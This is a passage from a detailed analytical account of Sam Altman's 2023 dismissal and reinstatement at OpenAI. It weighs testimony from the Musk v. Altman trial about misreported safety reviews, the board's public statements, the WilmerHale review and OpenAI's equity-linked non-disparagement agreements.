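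Sutskever did know some things firsthand. He said Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run, which he regarded as lying. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting demands from Dario Amodei, who before leaving OpenAI had wanted to run all its research and have Brockman fired. Both complaints are about management, and the first concerned Sutskever's own position in the company.

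Sutskever's evidence about safety reviews was all secondhand. The memo had a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason is Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its top lawyer, and the DSB is the deployment safety board. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether the model in question had gone through the board or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought at the time that he knew, but said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it."

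Eddy then asked him whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, and he said no. He had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and he now regarded secondhand knowledge as a reason to investigate further. So he conceded that he had not verified the claim, but he did not withdraw it. The memo had listed other people the directors could interview, and he did not know whether they had interviewed any of them. He thought the process that led to the dismissal had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

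### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

The model was GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was preparing to release in 2023. In a video deposition that the jury watched on 6 May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

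Murati checked with Kwon at the time and found that his account did not match Altman's. She had the board review the model anyway, as a precaution. According to the magazine, she asked Kwon on Slack, and he replied that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. An OpenAI representative told the magazine that the matter was "not a big deal".

Kwon's reply is the best evidence for this accusation. He wrote it at the time, before Altman's dismissal or any lawsuit, and he still works for OpenAI as its chief strategy officer. It is strong evidence that he had not knowingly told Altman the model could skip review. But Altman may have caused Kwon's confusion either by inventing the advice to get the model out faster, or by misremembering or stretching something that Kwon or another lawyer had said about a related question. Murati's "No" under oath supports the first explanation.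 Her remark that the two men were not saying the same thing is compatible with either.

Three witnesses supported this accusation under oath, but all three accounts seem to go back to what Altman told Murati and what Kwon wrote to her. Sutskever got the claim from Murati. When McCauley was asked in her deposition whether Altman had misrepresented the legal department's view, she said yes, "we saw screenshots to that effect" (Heath, 2026, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*). Those were presumably the screenshots in Sutskever's memo.

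According to Murati, the review went ahead because she insisted on it. The incident is evidence that the chief executive misinformed a senior colleague about a safety rule, and that the rule was followed that time because she didn't take his word for it.

Some press accounts have made the episode sound worse. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report on McCauley's testimony, described the false claim about the legal department as concerning a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India. In McCauley's deposition, as Heath printed it, these are separate incidents. The Indian release involved an earlier version of GPT-4, and the accusation is that Altman said nothing about it.

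### The GPT-4 features that the board thought had approval

In December 2022, while OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 for release, Altman told the directors that a safety panel had approved several of the model's new features, according to the magazine's reporters. Toner asked for the documentation and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features. One let customers "fine-tune" the model, or train it further on their own data for a particular task, and the other deployed it as a personal assistant.

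McCauley confirmed the outline of this in her deposition. When a lawyer asked whether one reason for the dismissal was Altman's representation that "three enhancements" to GPT-4 had all received the safety board's approval, she said, "Yes, that was a factor." She was agreeing to the lawyer's description, which is weaker evidence than an account in her own words. She also did not say in that answer whether the two features passed a review later.

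This accusation is more serious than the one about GPT-4 Turbo because Altman was speaking to the directors who supervised him, and because a director could check the approvals against paperwork. The innocent explanation would be that he confused features still waiting for a decision with features that had one, as a busy chief executive easily could. The directors would still have received wrong information about safety from the person they most depended on for it, and found out only because one of them asked to see the documents.

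Toner's testimony also casts some doubt on how reliable an approval was. She said that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", so nobody had a clear-cut way to test for safety, and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (reported from the court by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

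### The early release in India

In the third incident, Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and partner, released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the deployment safety board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's "AGI readiness" team, which studied how to prepare the world for superhuman AI, told the jury about it on 7 May 2026, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

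In McCauley's deposition the lawyer referred to a "joint" safety board, which suggests that Microsoft also had a part in the review. The rule seems to have bound both companies, and Microsoft was the one that went ahead. Nobody in these accounts says that Altman ordered the release. McCauley agreed that he had failed to disclose it. According to the magazine, she heard about it when an employee took her aside as she was leaving the December 2022 meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours and hadn't mentioned it. (The magazine called the model an early version of ChatGPT, whereas Campbell and McCauley both spoke of GPT-4.)

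The release is the best supported of the three incidents. Campbell, who worked on safety, and McCauley, a director, both testified to it, and neither relied on Sutskever's memo. Altman's reason for saying nothing is harder to establish. He may have concealed the release, or he may have thought a limited test by a partner was too minor to raise with directors, who had much else to discuss. He may also not have known about it before the meeting, though that would be surprising for a chief executive.

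Campbell said that the model did not present a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", so that people could rely on the process when a dangerous model came along. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify as an expert, made the same argument and called it a "process issue". The argument is reasonable, but it is also a concession, because witnesses against OpenAI would have had every reason to tell the jury if the model had been dangerous.

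The incident is more embarrassing because OpenAI publicly supported outside review. The company recommended independent audits in *Planning for AGI and beyond* only a few months after its closest partner released one of its models without completing the internal review. The recommendation was about future practice, but a reader would probably have assumed that the existing procedure was working.

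### What else the directors say they were not told

In 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that the lab should need the board's consent to release anything that might endanger humanity. Seven years later, by several accounts, the directors did not know that ChatGPT was coming out. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and she concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Zilis, also a director then, said the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to The Standard. She now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but her account matches Toner's and McCauley's.

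These witnesses complained that the board, which had the legal duty to oversee OpenAI, had no chance to ask about the release of ChatGPT. None of them said that the release had broken a rule on safety review. Their testimony about the search for a new director with expertise in AI safety also concerned oversight rather than a broken rule. According to Heath, the directors considered four researchers, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner testified that Altman had dragged his feet, had contributed to the board being "significantly" deadlocked, and had generally proposed people with a background in commercial start-ups instead. McCauley, answering more cautiously than the question was worded, said that the failure of the search had "exacerbated our concerns".

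Toner gave two further examples in her deposition. In April 2023 Altman wrote to the directors that D'Angelo should probably step down because his conflict of interest had grown too large. Quora had a product that used AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. The board had earlier agreed to disqualify only directors closely involved with a company training its own competing models, which Quora was not doing. Toner thought that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove D'Angelo, who had become a more active director after seeing a demonstration of GPT-4. She also said the directors learned that Altman owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund only through a conversation D'Angelo had at an outside dinner, although Altman was supposedly an independent board member with no financial interest in the company.

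McCauley said that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave the board. This was the claim she was best placed to judge, because she knew what she had said about Toner and didn't have to rely on anyone's screenshots. The claim was not about safety, though the dispute began with a paper in which Toner implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. Sutskever testified that he considered it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, that he had discussed Toner's position with Altman, and that at one point he had supported asking her to leave. Altman was therefore not alone in wanting Toner gone, and the complaint against him concerns what he told others about McCauley's view.

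McCauley testified that the nonprofit board's main way of overseeing the business was "being called into question" because the directors could not trust the information they were getting. In 2019 OpenAI had presented the nonprofit's control as the guarantee that investors' interests would not override its mission. Three of the directors who held that control in 2023, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley, have now said under oath that they doubted the honesty of Sam Altman, the chief executive they were supposed to oversee. This is the widest gap in the testimony between what OpenAI told the public and what insiders believed.

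### Campbell's testimony and her concession about xAI

Campbell joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024, after the company disbanded her team. She remembered a research organization where people commonly talked about AGI and safety, and said it became "more like a product-focused organization". OpenAI had two teams working on long-term safety when she arrived and eventually closed both. She said about half of her team left the company rather than take other jobs there.

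Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, she accepted that building AGI would probably take a lot of money, which is OpenAI's reason for having a commercial arm. She also agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's company.

Campbell's concession about xAI was awkward for Musk, who was presenting himself to the jury as the defender of OpenAI's safety mission while running a rival that his own witness thought less safe. It has little bearing on whether OpenAI followed its own procedures, since a company can neglect its rules and still be more careful than a competitor. Campbell called her opinion speculative, presumably because she had not worked at xAI. The concession does limit what can be inferred from her testimony about OpenAI's place in the industry. The failures that came out in court concern OpenAI because OpenAI was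 the defendant, and xAI's internal records did not get the same examination.

### Altman's answers

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Molo opened his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that." He told the court that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

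ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quoted Altman as saying of his dismissal, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He spoke of "misunderstandings", criticised how the directors had handled his removal, and said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations.

In a tense call after Altman's dismissal, according to people who were on it, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception, and he told them that he could not change his personality. One director took this as an admission that he lied and would go on lying. Altman told the magazine's reporters that he did not recall the exchange and that he might have meant that he tries to be a unifying force. He attributed much of the criticism to having been too eager to avoid conflict, especially early in his career.

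These replies concern Altman's character and intentions. They do not explain who told him that GPT-4 Turbo could skip review, or why he thought the safety panel had approved features that it had not. "Misunderstandings" could be a true answer to any one of the accusations. It may be less convincing as an answer to all of them, because each alleged mistake left fewer people checking Altman's decisions, and honest mistakes should sometimes have the opposite effect. But the list is one-sided partly because Sutskever was collecting examples for directors who were already considering whether to act, and his memo would not have included occasions when Altman had reported a safety rule accurately or been too strict about one.

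Altman and his critics partly agree on one explanation, his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear. Murati testified that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and she blamed the same habit for problems that continued after his return. Someone with that habit could mislead colleagues about safety reviews without having decided that the reviews were unimportant. That distinction would have mattered little to directors who relied on what he told them.

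### The witnesses' interests and their support for his return

Nearly everybody who testified had something to gain or lose. Murati and Sutskever now run competing companies, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman came back. Eddy questioned Sutskever about Toner's links to Anthropic. Toner was associated with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose former head, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei, and Sutskever recalled that Toner's paper had praised Anthropic. He also testified that the directors discussed a proposal, on the weekend after the dismissal, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He said the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of it than he was. OpenAI therefore has grounds to suggest that rivalry influenced the decision. However, the GPT-4 features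 and the Indian release happened almost a year before the dismissal, and a director's sympathy for Anthropic would not change whether a review had taken place.

Sutskever accused OpenAI's chief executive of dishonesty despite owning billions of dollars of the company's shares, which makes his testimony more credible than Musk's on the same subject. His vested shares, meaning those he had already earned, were worth roughly $4 billion in November 2023, according to Heath, who took the figure from texts in which Lightcap estimated the cost of paying out employees with and without Sutskever. Sutskever told the jury in May 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion. He also thought that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees.

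The depositions took place about two years after the dismissal and nearly three years after the Indian release, and the trial was later still. Sutskever often said he could not remember, even when asked who had requested the memo. The most important testimony about safety concerns events for which records from the time exist, especially Kwon's message about GPT-4 Turbo and the documentation that Toner requested.

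The strongest point in Altman's favour is that three of these witnesses wanted him back. Murati, who supplied the screenshots, testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive, that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She described her criticism of him as "completely management related". Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, judged that her records mostly confused her own story of the dismissal. Murati told the magazine that everything she had shared with the directors was accurate and that she stood behind it.

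Sutskever signed the letter calling for Altman's reinstatement because he believed OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. Campbell also signed, and told the jury she feared the staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

None of the three withdrew an accusation by supporting Altman's return. They were choosing between a chief executive they distrusted and the collapse of the company, and they could prefer him and still believe that he had lied. Their choice does suggest that they did not think the safety incidents made a disaster likely. If Murati had believed in November 2023 that Altman's conduct over GPT-4 Turbo made one likely, her support for him would be very hard to explain.

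### Candour about procedure

The testimony fairly firmly supports the view that Altman gave colleagues and directors incorrect information about safety reviews. The evidence is strongest for the claim about the legal department, where a message from the time supports Murati's account, and for the unreviewed release in India, where two witnesses agree that it happened. It is less certain whether Altman knew the information was false, and no court has decided that question. The jury in *Musk v. Altman* ruled only that Musk had sued too late.

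The accusations are that statements made inside the company misled Murati and the directors. The witnesses did not point to a public announcement in which OpenAI claimed that the GPT-4 features or the Indian test had passed review. Outsiders were affected indirectly, because they relied on the directors to know what was happening at the company.

The memo and the testimony offer very little evidence of hidden fears of catastrophe. Nobody described a private estimate of the chance that AI would kill large numbers of people, or a test result that OpenAI had kept quiet because it was frightening. Murati complained about management, and Campbell thought the model in India was not especially risky. Sutskever told the jury that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of a safe AGI, but that was a judgement about the person in charge. It resembles the worry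 that Sutskever and Brockman raised with Musk and Altman in 2017.

By his 2025 deposition, Sutskever had become resigned about who would control AGI. He said that whoever ends up in charge of it will most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing that person is "like choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for someone others would describe as a saint to get there.

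## How the firing of Sam Altman was explained in public

### The announcement of 17 November

On 16 November 2023 Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document ending Altman's employment. They told him by video call the next day and gave the public one sentence of explanation. OpenAI (2023) announced that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board in its duties. The directors gave no example of anything Altman had said or left out. They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit soon afterwards. The announcement mentioned safety only as one of the functions Murati already ran.

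The four directors knew much more than they announced. They had Sutskever's memo, in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and devoted a section to a safety review. "Not consistently candid" is a politer version of the same charge, so the announcement matched what the directors believed. But nobody could tell from it whether Altman had hidden a fraud or told several smaller untruths.

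According to the magazine investigation of April 2026, the directors kept the message short on legal advice. The lawyers' reasoning is not public, but they were probably worried that calling a famous executive a liar would invite a defamation suit. Altman himself raised the possibility of lawsuits that weekend, wondering in a text to Murati whether the directors were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits against me". Giving examples would also have exposed the people who supplied them. Most of the screenshots came from Murati, whom the announcement presented as the person who would steady the company.

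Murati did not come forward either. Field reported that, according to Toner's testimony, Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision. Murati apparently wanted the board to "legitimize" the firing before she would stay on as interim chief executive, but Toner thought only Murati could do that. Toner said Murati was waiting "to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realize how much she herself could influence the outcome.

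The board's silence hurt it most with Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and learned of the decision moments before it became public. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the phrase about candour "just didn't sort of suffice", and that he had asked the directors for the incidents behind it and got none, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Reid Hoffman, an investor in OpenAI who sat on Microsoft's board, called around looking for evidence of embezzlement or sexual harassment and found none. Without a crime or a list of incidents to explain the firing, Nadella suspected "jealousies", Courthouse News reported.

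### What staff heard that weekend

At a hurried meeting after Altman's removal, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to The Information, which linked the question to earlier arguments among staff over whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed source, reported that Altman and the board had disagreed about safety, the speed of development and commercialisation. Sutskever himself told staff that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's ability to supervise the development of AI, according to Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*.

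On Saturday Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent staff a memo saying "definitively" that the decision to fire Altman was not a response to "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed the memo in full.

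McCauley's later testimony contradicts what Lightcap's memo said about safety. She agreed that Altman's claim about the GPT-4 approvals was a factor in the firing, and a false report about safety approvals is surely related to safety practices. Lightcap may not have known this. He wrote that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that he and his colleagues had since had several conversations with the board, so he was passing on his understanding of what the board had said. The directors may have told him only that no dangerous model or security breach led to the firing, which seems to be true. He also needed to reassure employees, and a broad denial was more useful for that than a careful one.

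On Sunday the board itself wrote to staff. It defended its decision as "the only path to advance and defend the mission" and said that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. The message was slightly fuller than Friday's announcement because it linked his candour to the board's job of defending the mission, but the directors again described no specific incidents. Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name on the statement.

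That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. In a post early on Monday, Shear (2023) wrote that he had checked the reasoning before taking the job and that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He wrote that its reasoning was "completely different from that" but didn't say what it was.

Some readers focused on the word "specific", with good reason. Shear's sentence is consistent with everything the directors later said under oath, because none of them described a dispute over whether a particular model was safe to release. It could also be true if they fired Altman partly for misinforming them about safety reviews, whereas Lightcap's statement could not. Still, a reader who saw only Shear's post would probably have drawn the same conclusion as Lightcap.

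### The "evil coup"

Altman's side had its own explanation. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications specialist advising Altman, blamed rogue "effective altruists". People in this movement try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and many rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Hoffman passed a version of this theory about effective altruists to Nadella.

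The theory had some support in Toner's links to Open Philanthropy, a hub of the movement, and in the proposed merger with Anthropic that Sutskever described under oath. But Toner disputes his account of that proposal. In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz found her denial highly credible and reported her as saying that the brief talk of a merger had nothing to do with the rest of the events. Mowshowitz worries a great deal about AI risk and has an interest in clearing the movement, so his judgment is weaker evidence than the documents.

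The documents give little support to the theory that the firing was an ideological plot. Sutskever and Murati supplied the case against Altman, and most of their complaints were about management and honesty. D'Angelo voted for the firing and then kept his seat on the board that brought Altman back, which would have been odd if Altman's allies had thought he was part of such a plot. Altman and Brockman may still have believed in a coup that weekend. Sutskever had kept his memo from Altman, so neither man had read the case against them.

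### Five days to reinstatement

Investors began to react within hours. Thrive Capital, a venture firm founded by Josh Kushner, had been about to lead a deal valuing OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times the $29 billion that Fortune (2023) still gave as its value that weekend. The deal included a tender offer, an organised sale in which employees of a private company can turn their shares into cash. Employees stood to sell up to $1 billion of stock, according to a Financial Times report that Today in the Markets reposted. Thrive put the deal on hold and indicated that it would go through only if Altman returned.

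Microsoft meanwhile gave the staff somewhere to go. California Insider, citing trial exhibits, reported that by 18 November Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company for them. On Monday Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman, and it was ready to take everyone who followed them. Nadella testified that he also wanted to stop the two men from founding a rival company or going to Google or Musk. Microsoft had a large investment to protect, and its offer made the staff's threat to leave believable.

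More than 750 employees, almost the whole company, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Murati, who had been planning to rehire Altman before Shear replaced her, signed first. Toner later described the board's choice as either "Control Z", meaning undoing the firing, or letting the company fall apart.

On Tuesday 21 November the directors gave in. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, formerly Facebook's chief technology officer, and Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined the board. Fortune (2023) reported that Shear, who had held the job for about 72 hours, wrote that he was "deeply pleased" and that this was the path that "maximized safety".

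### What a signature shows

The letter is weak evidence that the people who knew Altman best thought well of him, because many employees were choosing between a large payout and a large risk of none. If the 750 signatories had shared $1 billion equally, each would have received about $1.3 million. The real shares were certainly unequal, and some people had little or nothing to sell.

Threatening to quit was also less of a sacrifice than it seems. Anyone who left for Microsoft would probably have given up the payout too, so employees with shares had very little reason to go. Signing still made sense as a bet that the board would give in before anyone had to quit. According to the magazine, some who hesitated got pleading calls and messages from colleagues. With nearly everyone signing, a missing name would have stood out.

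The board had also never told most signatories what the accusations were, so they had no way to judge them. In the part of the letter that Field quotes, the signatories criticize "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and the replacement of Murati, which someone could do while believing that Altman lied.

Sutskever signed the letter even though he had written the memo, and Murati signed even though she had supplied most of its examples. On Sunday night she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" he could not be chief executive, as if she were hearing them for the first time. She also told him that the letter "wouldn't matter" because the directors didn't care if everyone quit. Campbell, who worked on safety, signed because she thought Microsoft would be worse. The money doesn't show that the other signers were insincere, and many probably did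 admire Altman. But people would have signed whether they trusted him or not, so the number of signatures is almost no evidence of how many did. A refusal would have been more informative, because of what the person might lose.

After his return, Altman wrote to staff that OpenAI "didn't lose a single employee". That was a fair measure of the success of the campaign to reinstate him, but it had little to do with whether the directors had been right.

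### The WilmerHale review

The departing directors left on condition that somebody investigate their allegations. Two people told the magazine that Altman had worried that an investigation alone would make him look guilty, which he denies. He agreed to a narrower-sounding "review", which OpenAI described as an "independent review of recent events" when it announced his return.

Taylor and Summers, who had both joined the board after close conversations with Altman, ran the investigation as a two-man committee and hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December. During the crisis, Altman had texted Nadella a proposed settlement with himself as chief executive and Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo as the board, "and then bret [Taylor] handles the investigation". The outcome roughly matched this proposal. McCauley testified that when the old board had considered Taylor for a seat, she had worried about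 his deference to Altman.

Nadella also had a say in who would join them on the board. According to GeekWire, he testified that he had objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and had suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation. He said that OpenAI's side had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Desmond-Hellmann joined the board on the day it announced the review's outcome.

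In March 2024 OpenAI published the outcome of WilmerHale's review as a press release and a short summary, about 800 words in all. The law firm had read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. According to the summary, the old board fired Altman because of a loss of trust, not out of worry about "product safety or security", the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and partners. The lawyers found that the directors had acted within their discretion but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The board, which still included D'Angelo, declared unanimously that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders, and Altman regained his board seat.

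WilmerHale concluded that the November announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", meaning that the directors did fire Altman because they thought he wasn't candid. The new board endorsed this finding although it helped the directors it had replaced. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the firing was an effective-altruist coup. But the summary leaves open whether Altman had in fact been candid. "Did not mandate removal" means only that the board wasn't obliged to fire him, which would be true whether he had lied occasionally or never.

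The exclusion of safety is also narrow. "Product safety" suggests worry that a model might hurt people, and no witness has claimed that this worry caused the firing. If a chief executive wrongly said that a safety panel had approved something, that could count as loss of trust instead. The wording may be exact in that sense, but most people would take it to mean that safety had nothing to do with the firing.

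The public got only the summary. OODA Loop (2024) reported that the lawyers had "submitted their report" and that OpenAI was not publishing it, which suggests that a written report existed. Two years later, people involved told the magazine that nobody had written one and that the lawyers had briefed Taylor and Summers orally. Taylor confirmed the main point, saying that, given the briefings, there had been "no need for a formal written report". Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". The dispute is unresolved, and it is hard to see how anyone outside could resolve it without a document.

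Six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency. One employee said the investigators cared about "what happened during the board drama, and not the history of his integrity". Some of the lawyers answered that the inquiry was independent, careful and comprehensive, and Taylor also defended it as thorough. Field reported in The Verge's live blog of the trial that Zilis, who had sent Altman a kind text after his dismissal, testified that her greatest concern was that the public had not learned from the review what really happened. Her complaint is unsurprising because she was by then a witness for Musk, but some OpenAI executives had also expected extensive findings.

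### Toner and McCauley speak in May 2024

Toner gave her first detailed public account on a podcast six months after the firing. According to Fortune (2024), she said Altman had for years made it very difficult for the board to do its job by withholding information and misrepresenting things. She also denied a popular rumour that a technological breakthrough had frightened the directors. The same month, she and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot be relied on to govern themselves under pressure to make a profit.

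Taylor and Summers rejected the claims in a reply in the same publication, and said WilmerHale had found that no safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. But Toner had complained that the board could not supervise someone who kept things from it, which is not quite the same as saying that a safety concern caused the firing. Their reply also relied on findings that, as far as outsiders could tell, only they and the lawyers who briefed them knew in full.

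Toner's account has stayed consistent. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, she testified in 2026 that the directors had discussed among themselves "a pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Her account would have been more useful in November 2023, when staff and investors were still forming their views.

### Honesty, power or safety

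Doubts about Altman's honesty are the best-documented explanation for his firing. They appear in the announcement, the Sunday memo, the testimony of three of the four directors who fired him and the summary by the board that restored him. The people behind these accounts had opposing interests, so their agreement suggests the explanation is at least partly true. But it doesn't explain the timing. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Murati had set out her complaints in a document dated 30 September 2022, which was apparently shared with Altman, and the dispute over GPT-4's approvals came in December 2022.

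The struggle for control of the board explains the timing much better. By Sutskever's account, departures from the board had removed the majority that used to protect Altman. By November the board had six members, and four wanted him out. Altman had suggested in April that D'Angelo should leave, and he was now trying to remove Toner. If an ally had taken her seat, the vote would have been three to three. Directors who already doubted him therefore had a reason to act quickly and in secret, which WilmerHale faulted them for doing. In *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Al-Sibai concluded from a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey that power struggles were the cause.

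It is harder to say why the directors would have wanted the power. Toner and McCauley held no equity and gave up their seats in the settlement. Sutskever risked a fortune in shares. He had a personal grievance over who ran research, so ambition or hurt pride may have influenced him, but neither explains why three outside directors agreed with him.

The evidence least supports the explanation that cautious directors wanted to slow down a chief executive who was reckless about safety. Nobody has testified that the board wanted to stop a particular model. The directors also hired a replacement, Shear, who said he had their support for commercialising OpenAI's products, which is a strange choice if they wanted to slow the company down. But Shear was known to take AI risk seriously, and Altman praised Shear's "dedication to AI safety", so the choice doesn't settle the question.

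Safety seems to have mattered in another way, by making dishonesty look so serious. McCauley testified that the board was losing its oversight at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". On the Sunday night Murati texted Altman that the directors just did not want his "hand on agi". Her text is a better guide than most of the later testimony, because she wrote it during the crisis and it told Altman something he would not want to hear. If it is accurate, the public denials about safety left out a large part of what the directors were thinking.

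Murati's own view is less clear. In her testimony, she criticised only Altman's management. But *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) summarises reporting by Karen Hao for The Atlantic, according to which Murati told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". The two statements are consistent if she thought a bad manager should not be in charge of AGI. The 2023 remark is reported secondhand, whereas she testified under oath. By the time she testified, however, she ran a competing company and had publicly backed Altman's return.

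## Exit agreements that tied equity to silence

In May 2024, six months after Altman's return, outsiders learned that OpenAI had been telling departing employees they could lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. This was one reason so few former employees had criticised it. The promise was secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

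Kelsey Piper (2024) broke the story in Vox on 17 May with *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, in the week when the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned. Five days later she published a second Vox article, for which she had read hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

### From resignation to signature

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, shares in the company's value that employees earn, or "vest", over time. Equity makes up most of the expected pay at many start-ups, and employees there treat vested equity much like salary they have already received.

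In its termination letters, OpenAI told departing employees that anyone with vested equity units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. A release of claims is a promise not to sue, and companies often offer severance pay in return for one. In this agreement, OpenAI's side of the bargain was that the employee "will retain all equity Units" already vested, so it was in effect offering people what they already owned.

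The release also required employees to keep silent. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main clauses. The employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm" its reputation. Defamation and libel concern false statements, but a true statement can be disparaging. The employee also had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever", and became liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach, with no upper limit. Piper reported that a former employee would break the agreement even by acknowledging that it existed.

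Departing employees had little time to decide whether to sign, and most did. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, although the letter gave 60. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book".

After one departing employee refused the first agreement and went to a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new papers. Instead of threatening to cancel his units, they said that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Tender offers were practically the only way to get money for OpenAI units, so he could have owned millions of dollars on paper that he couldn't spend.

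OpenAI said its authority came from the incorporation papers of the holding company that handled staff equity. According to Vox, departing employees lost their vested units under those papers if they did not sign a release within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero, and it had absolute discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) described another clause in a document about Aestas, the company OpenAI had set up to manage the sales. The clause let OpenAI buy out a former employee at "Fair Market Value" at any time. Each time staff received units, they had told the tax authorities that the fair market value was $0. They asked OpenAI whether it could use the same figure to take their units for nothing. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never cancelled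 vested equity or required anyone to sell at $0.

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that OpenAI's threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" over the resale of units but was far from the only private company to do so. The threat to bar people from selling their units was therefore easier to defend than the threat to cancel the units, and it would have kept people quiet nearly as well.

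### One leaver's choice in dollars

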